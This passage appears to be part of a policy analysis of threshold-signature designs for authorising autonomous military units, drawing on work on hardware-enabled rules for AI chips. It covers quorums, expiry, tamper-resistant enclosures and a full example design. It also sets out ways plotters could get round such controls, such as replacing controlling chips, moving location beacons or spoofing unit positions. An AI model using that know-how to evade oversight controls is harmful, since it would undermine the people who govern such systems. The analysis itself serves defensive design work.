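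Ray and Saraswathi asked how the threshold for spending digital money should change over time. In their example, two out of three executives must sign to spend a company's bitcoin. After a year one executive's signature is enough, and after five years the chairman can spend the money alone, in case all three executives have lost their keys.

In their model, the owner's chance of having enough keys is p(τ) × e^(−λt) and the attacker's is q(τ) × e^(−γt). Here τ is the proportion of keys required, t is time, and λ and γ are the rates at which the two lose access. With the same curves for p and q as in their single-threshold model, their formula for the best threshold in any period can be written as

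τ = √[(a + b − 2a/A) / (ab)]

where A is the average of e^(−γt) over the period, giving more weight to times when the owner is likelier to have access. When A = 1, this is the formula for a single threshold. If the attacker loses access, A shrinks from each period to the next and the best threshold falls with it. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, an owner who loses access at 10% a year, an attacker who loses it at 1% a year and a change of rule after five years, the best threshold falls from 0.76 to 0.69. A high threshold is there to keep the attacker out, and it becomes less useful as he becomes less of a threat.

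If only the owner loses access, A stays at 1 and there is no reason to change the threshold. If the attacker gains access, for example because frequent use exposes the keys, Ray and Saraswathi say that the threshold should still fall as long as he gains more slowly than the owner loses, and should rise otherwise. But their formula appears to imply that the best threshold should rise whenever the attacker gains at all, because the average of e^(γt) is larger in a later period for any positive γ. In the example, an attacker who gains access at 1% a year raises the best threshold from 0.79 to 0.85, although the owner loses access ten times as fast. The model can't be used over long periods in this case, because the attacker's probability eventually exceeds one.

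Two of the model's assumptions also limit its usefulness to a government. It reduces the owner's chances by the same proportion at every threshold, whereas losing key holders harms high thresholds most. If the chance that a holder is missing rises from 10% to 30%, a 5-of-5 quorum's chance of success falls from 59% to 17%, but a 2-of-5 quorum's falls only from almost 100% to 97%. Missing holders can therefore be a good reason for a lower threshold even if plotters have not become weaker. The model also treats the owner's access and the attacker's as independent. A plotter who isolates key holders both weakens the lawful government and helps himself, so the model does not support lowering the threshold when key holders fall silent.

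A government could also set a low threshold for releasing the units and a higher one for keeping them in action. Three holders might be able to release them immediately, with six needed to continue after two hours. This suits an invasion, since speed matters early and evidence arrives later. But units stationed near the capital could surround the parliament within two hours, so the capture coalition would be three. The lower threshold is safe only if the force it releases is too small or too far away to seize the government.

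### Changing rules and letting them expire

Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses thresholds for changing, continuing and ending a set of rules for AI chips. The chips would have a tamper-resistant enclosure and a processor that checks what they are doing. They might, for instance, refuse to train a very large AI model that has not passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if the agreed approvers, probably major states or groups of states, had signed them cryptographically.

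In the basic version, a new set of rules takes effect only if every approver signs it. Each set expires after a period such as three months, and chips lock down if nothing replaces it. A majority of approvers is enough to extend the current set.

Unanimity prevents some states from writing rules that harm another. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is likely to include someone even more willing. A supermajority rule, possibly one that gives some states more votes than others, avoids this. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine to slow down the chips that one of them relies on. They say n − k votes are enough to block a change, but it takes n − k + 1.

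Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. If every extension needed unanimity, one state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and would gain most if it had secretly freed its own chips from the rules. Letting a majority extend the rules prevents one state from blackmailing the others this way, though if there are only three approvers, two can still blackmail the third. Majority approval also allows a new kind of cheating, in which some approvers sign a stricter set of rules and then secretly extend the old set for their own data centres. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions.

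Aarne and Petrie also discuss deliberately accepting the veto, so that AI development continues only while all the major states consent. A gentler option is a fallback ruleset that would still let chips do small computations after their rules expired, a guarantee which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. States might then accept majority decisions more readily, but the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

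Using different thresholds for changing and continuing also works well for armed force. Suppose an operation needs a fresh approval every day for 30 days. If each approval takes six of nine holders, there is a 22% chance that at least one fails. If five can extend an operation that six have approved, the chance is 2.6%. The lower threshold passes the easiest-route test only if plotters would gain too little from extending the original order. For example, if five holders could keep units outside the parliament after a one-day ceremony, they would be a capture coalition.

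A group could also seize control by changing the rules. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that different updates could need different approvers, and that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. If using the army officially took six holders but five could lower that threshold, five would be enough to use it.

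The fallback needs more thought for weapons than for chips. A chip that locks down costs its owner money, but a ground unit that shuts down in battle may lose the battle. Shutting down is also not always enough, because units that stop while surrounding a parliament are still surrounding it. So what units do when their approval expires should depend on where they are.

The physical protection may be the hardest part to transfer. Aarne and Petrie call the use of such hardware in military systems quite speculative, and ask how to stop a country at war from replacing the controlling chip with an unrestricted one. A usurper with access to the depots could try the same replacement. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that permanently disables a chip when it detects tampering. On a battlefield, this would also let saboteurs disable the army by tampering with its chips, so the blocking coalition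 would include anyone who could physically reach the machines.

### Limits on size and place

Suppose the country has 10,000 ground units, and 500 would be enough to surround the parliament and the main ministries. If three key holders can release 100 units at a time, they can release all 500 in five requests. A limit on each request therefore doesn't prevent a seizure unless there is also a limit on how many units are deployed at once. With a total limit of 100, three key holders can approve small jobs such as guarding power stations, but a seizure still needs six approvals. The 100 units must also stay out of the capital, where they could arrest key holders.

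A lower threshold for defence abroad than for use at home is harder to enforce, because the machines have to distinguish the two. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. They imagine drones trained to refuse offensive acts, but count this among their most speculative ideas. They also ask which strikes on enemy territory would still be defensive.

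Limiting where a force can operate requires less judgement than limiting what it can be used for. One proposal for data centres uses chips that lock unless they can confirm that they are close to an authorised server. Ground units could similarly need a signal from beacons near the border to operate. But an invader could destroy the beacons, and a plotter could move one to the capital. It would be safer for the units to compare several sources of position with a stored map, and to stay where they are if the sources disagree. Changing the map would then have to be at least as hard as sending the units into the capital.

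### A complete design

The table gives one design for the hypothetical country. Its numbers are based on the illustrative probabilities used throughout, so they show how the parts fit together and are not a recommendation for a real army.

| Part | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Key holders | n = 9, three each from the governing party, the opposition and the highest court | A shortage of independent candidates would favour fewer holders |
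| Deputies | One for each holder, chosen by the same group and living elsewhere, who can act after 30 minutes' silence | If plotters could easily isolate holders, the wait should be longer |
| Limited uses | k = 5, for defence of the border zone or for up to 100 units in total elsewhere, never in the capital | If the units could not reliably keep to the map, k should be 6 |
| All other uses | k = 6 | A W below about 230 would favour 5, and one above about 40,000 would favour 7 |
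| Stopping | Five holders for limited uses, four for all others | If police could handle unrest without the units, three could be enough to stop them at home |
| Expiry | Seven days for limited uses, 12 hours for all others | Heavy jamming would favour longer approvals at the border |
| Changes to rules, maps or software | k = 7, with 30 days' notice | Frequent software faults would favour a shorter notice period |
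| Override | After an hour, one holder from each group can release units in the border zone for 24 hours, unless any other holder objects | If the map were unreliable, there should be no override |

The two main thresholds differ because W is lower at the border than in the capital. With nine holders, the best-threshold formula gives 5 for any W between about 1.4 and 230, and 6 for any W between about 230 and 40,000. At the border, legitimate orders are common and delay can lose territory. In the capital, legitimate orders are rare, soldiers or police may be able to carry them out instead, and a misused unit is close to the parliament. A country that expected frequent armed uprisings and had no other forces would have a lower W at home and might use 5 for everything.

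Five is also the smallest quorum that two separate groups of holders can't both reach. If nine willing holders each take ten minutes on average to answer, at least five approve within 15 minutes 97% of the time, and at least six 88% of the time. If commanders at the border could not wait 15 minutes, speeding up communications would be better than lowering the quorum to four.

Every rule change needs at least one approval from each group, because two groups have only six keys between them. Each group can therefore veto changes to the map and the thresholds, much as each major state could with the chip rules. Blocking a rule change does no immediate harm to the country's defence, so this veto is much less dangerous than a veto over operations. Urgent repairs are an exception, because a fault that let outsiders control the units could do a lot of damage during the 30 days' notice. A country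 with less confidence in its software might therefore let seven holders waive the notice.

At the border, five holders can renew an approval every week. Over a year of war, the chance that at least one of those votes falls short is 4.5%, before counting the deputies. Holders can also vote several days early, which gives them time to find a missing colleague. If an approval lapses, border units hold their positions and defend themselves, and all other units return to their depots. In the capital, twelve hours is short enough to limit a deception, but it would not prevent a seizure that took one hour.

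The override adds little because the deputies already keep five keys usable 95% of the time in the attack that removes half of all the people involved. With the override, the country's chance of being able to act rises to 98%, a reasonable gain for the border, where the units can't reach the parliament. If the deputies lived in the capital beside the holders, one strike could remove both, and the override would matter much more.

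Under the easiest-route test, plotters need six approvals to send units into the capital. They need only five if they can make the units misread their position, and only three, through the override, if they can also isolate the other six holders and their deputies for an hour. The capital's protection therefore depends on the map as much as on the threshold. A country that doubted the map could drop the override and require six approvals for everything, but this would raise the blocking risk at the border from 0.09% to 0.83% before counting the deputies.

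It takes five holders to block use of the units at the border and four elsewhere, so no group of three can do it alone. But two groups together can do anything except change the rules. If the governing party gained control of the court, it would have the six keys needed to use the units against the parliament. A threshold of seven would prevent that, but it would also let the three opposition holders keep the army in its depots during an invasion.
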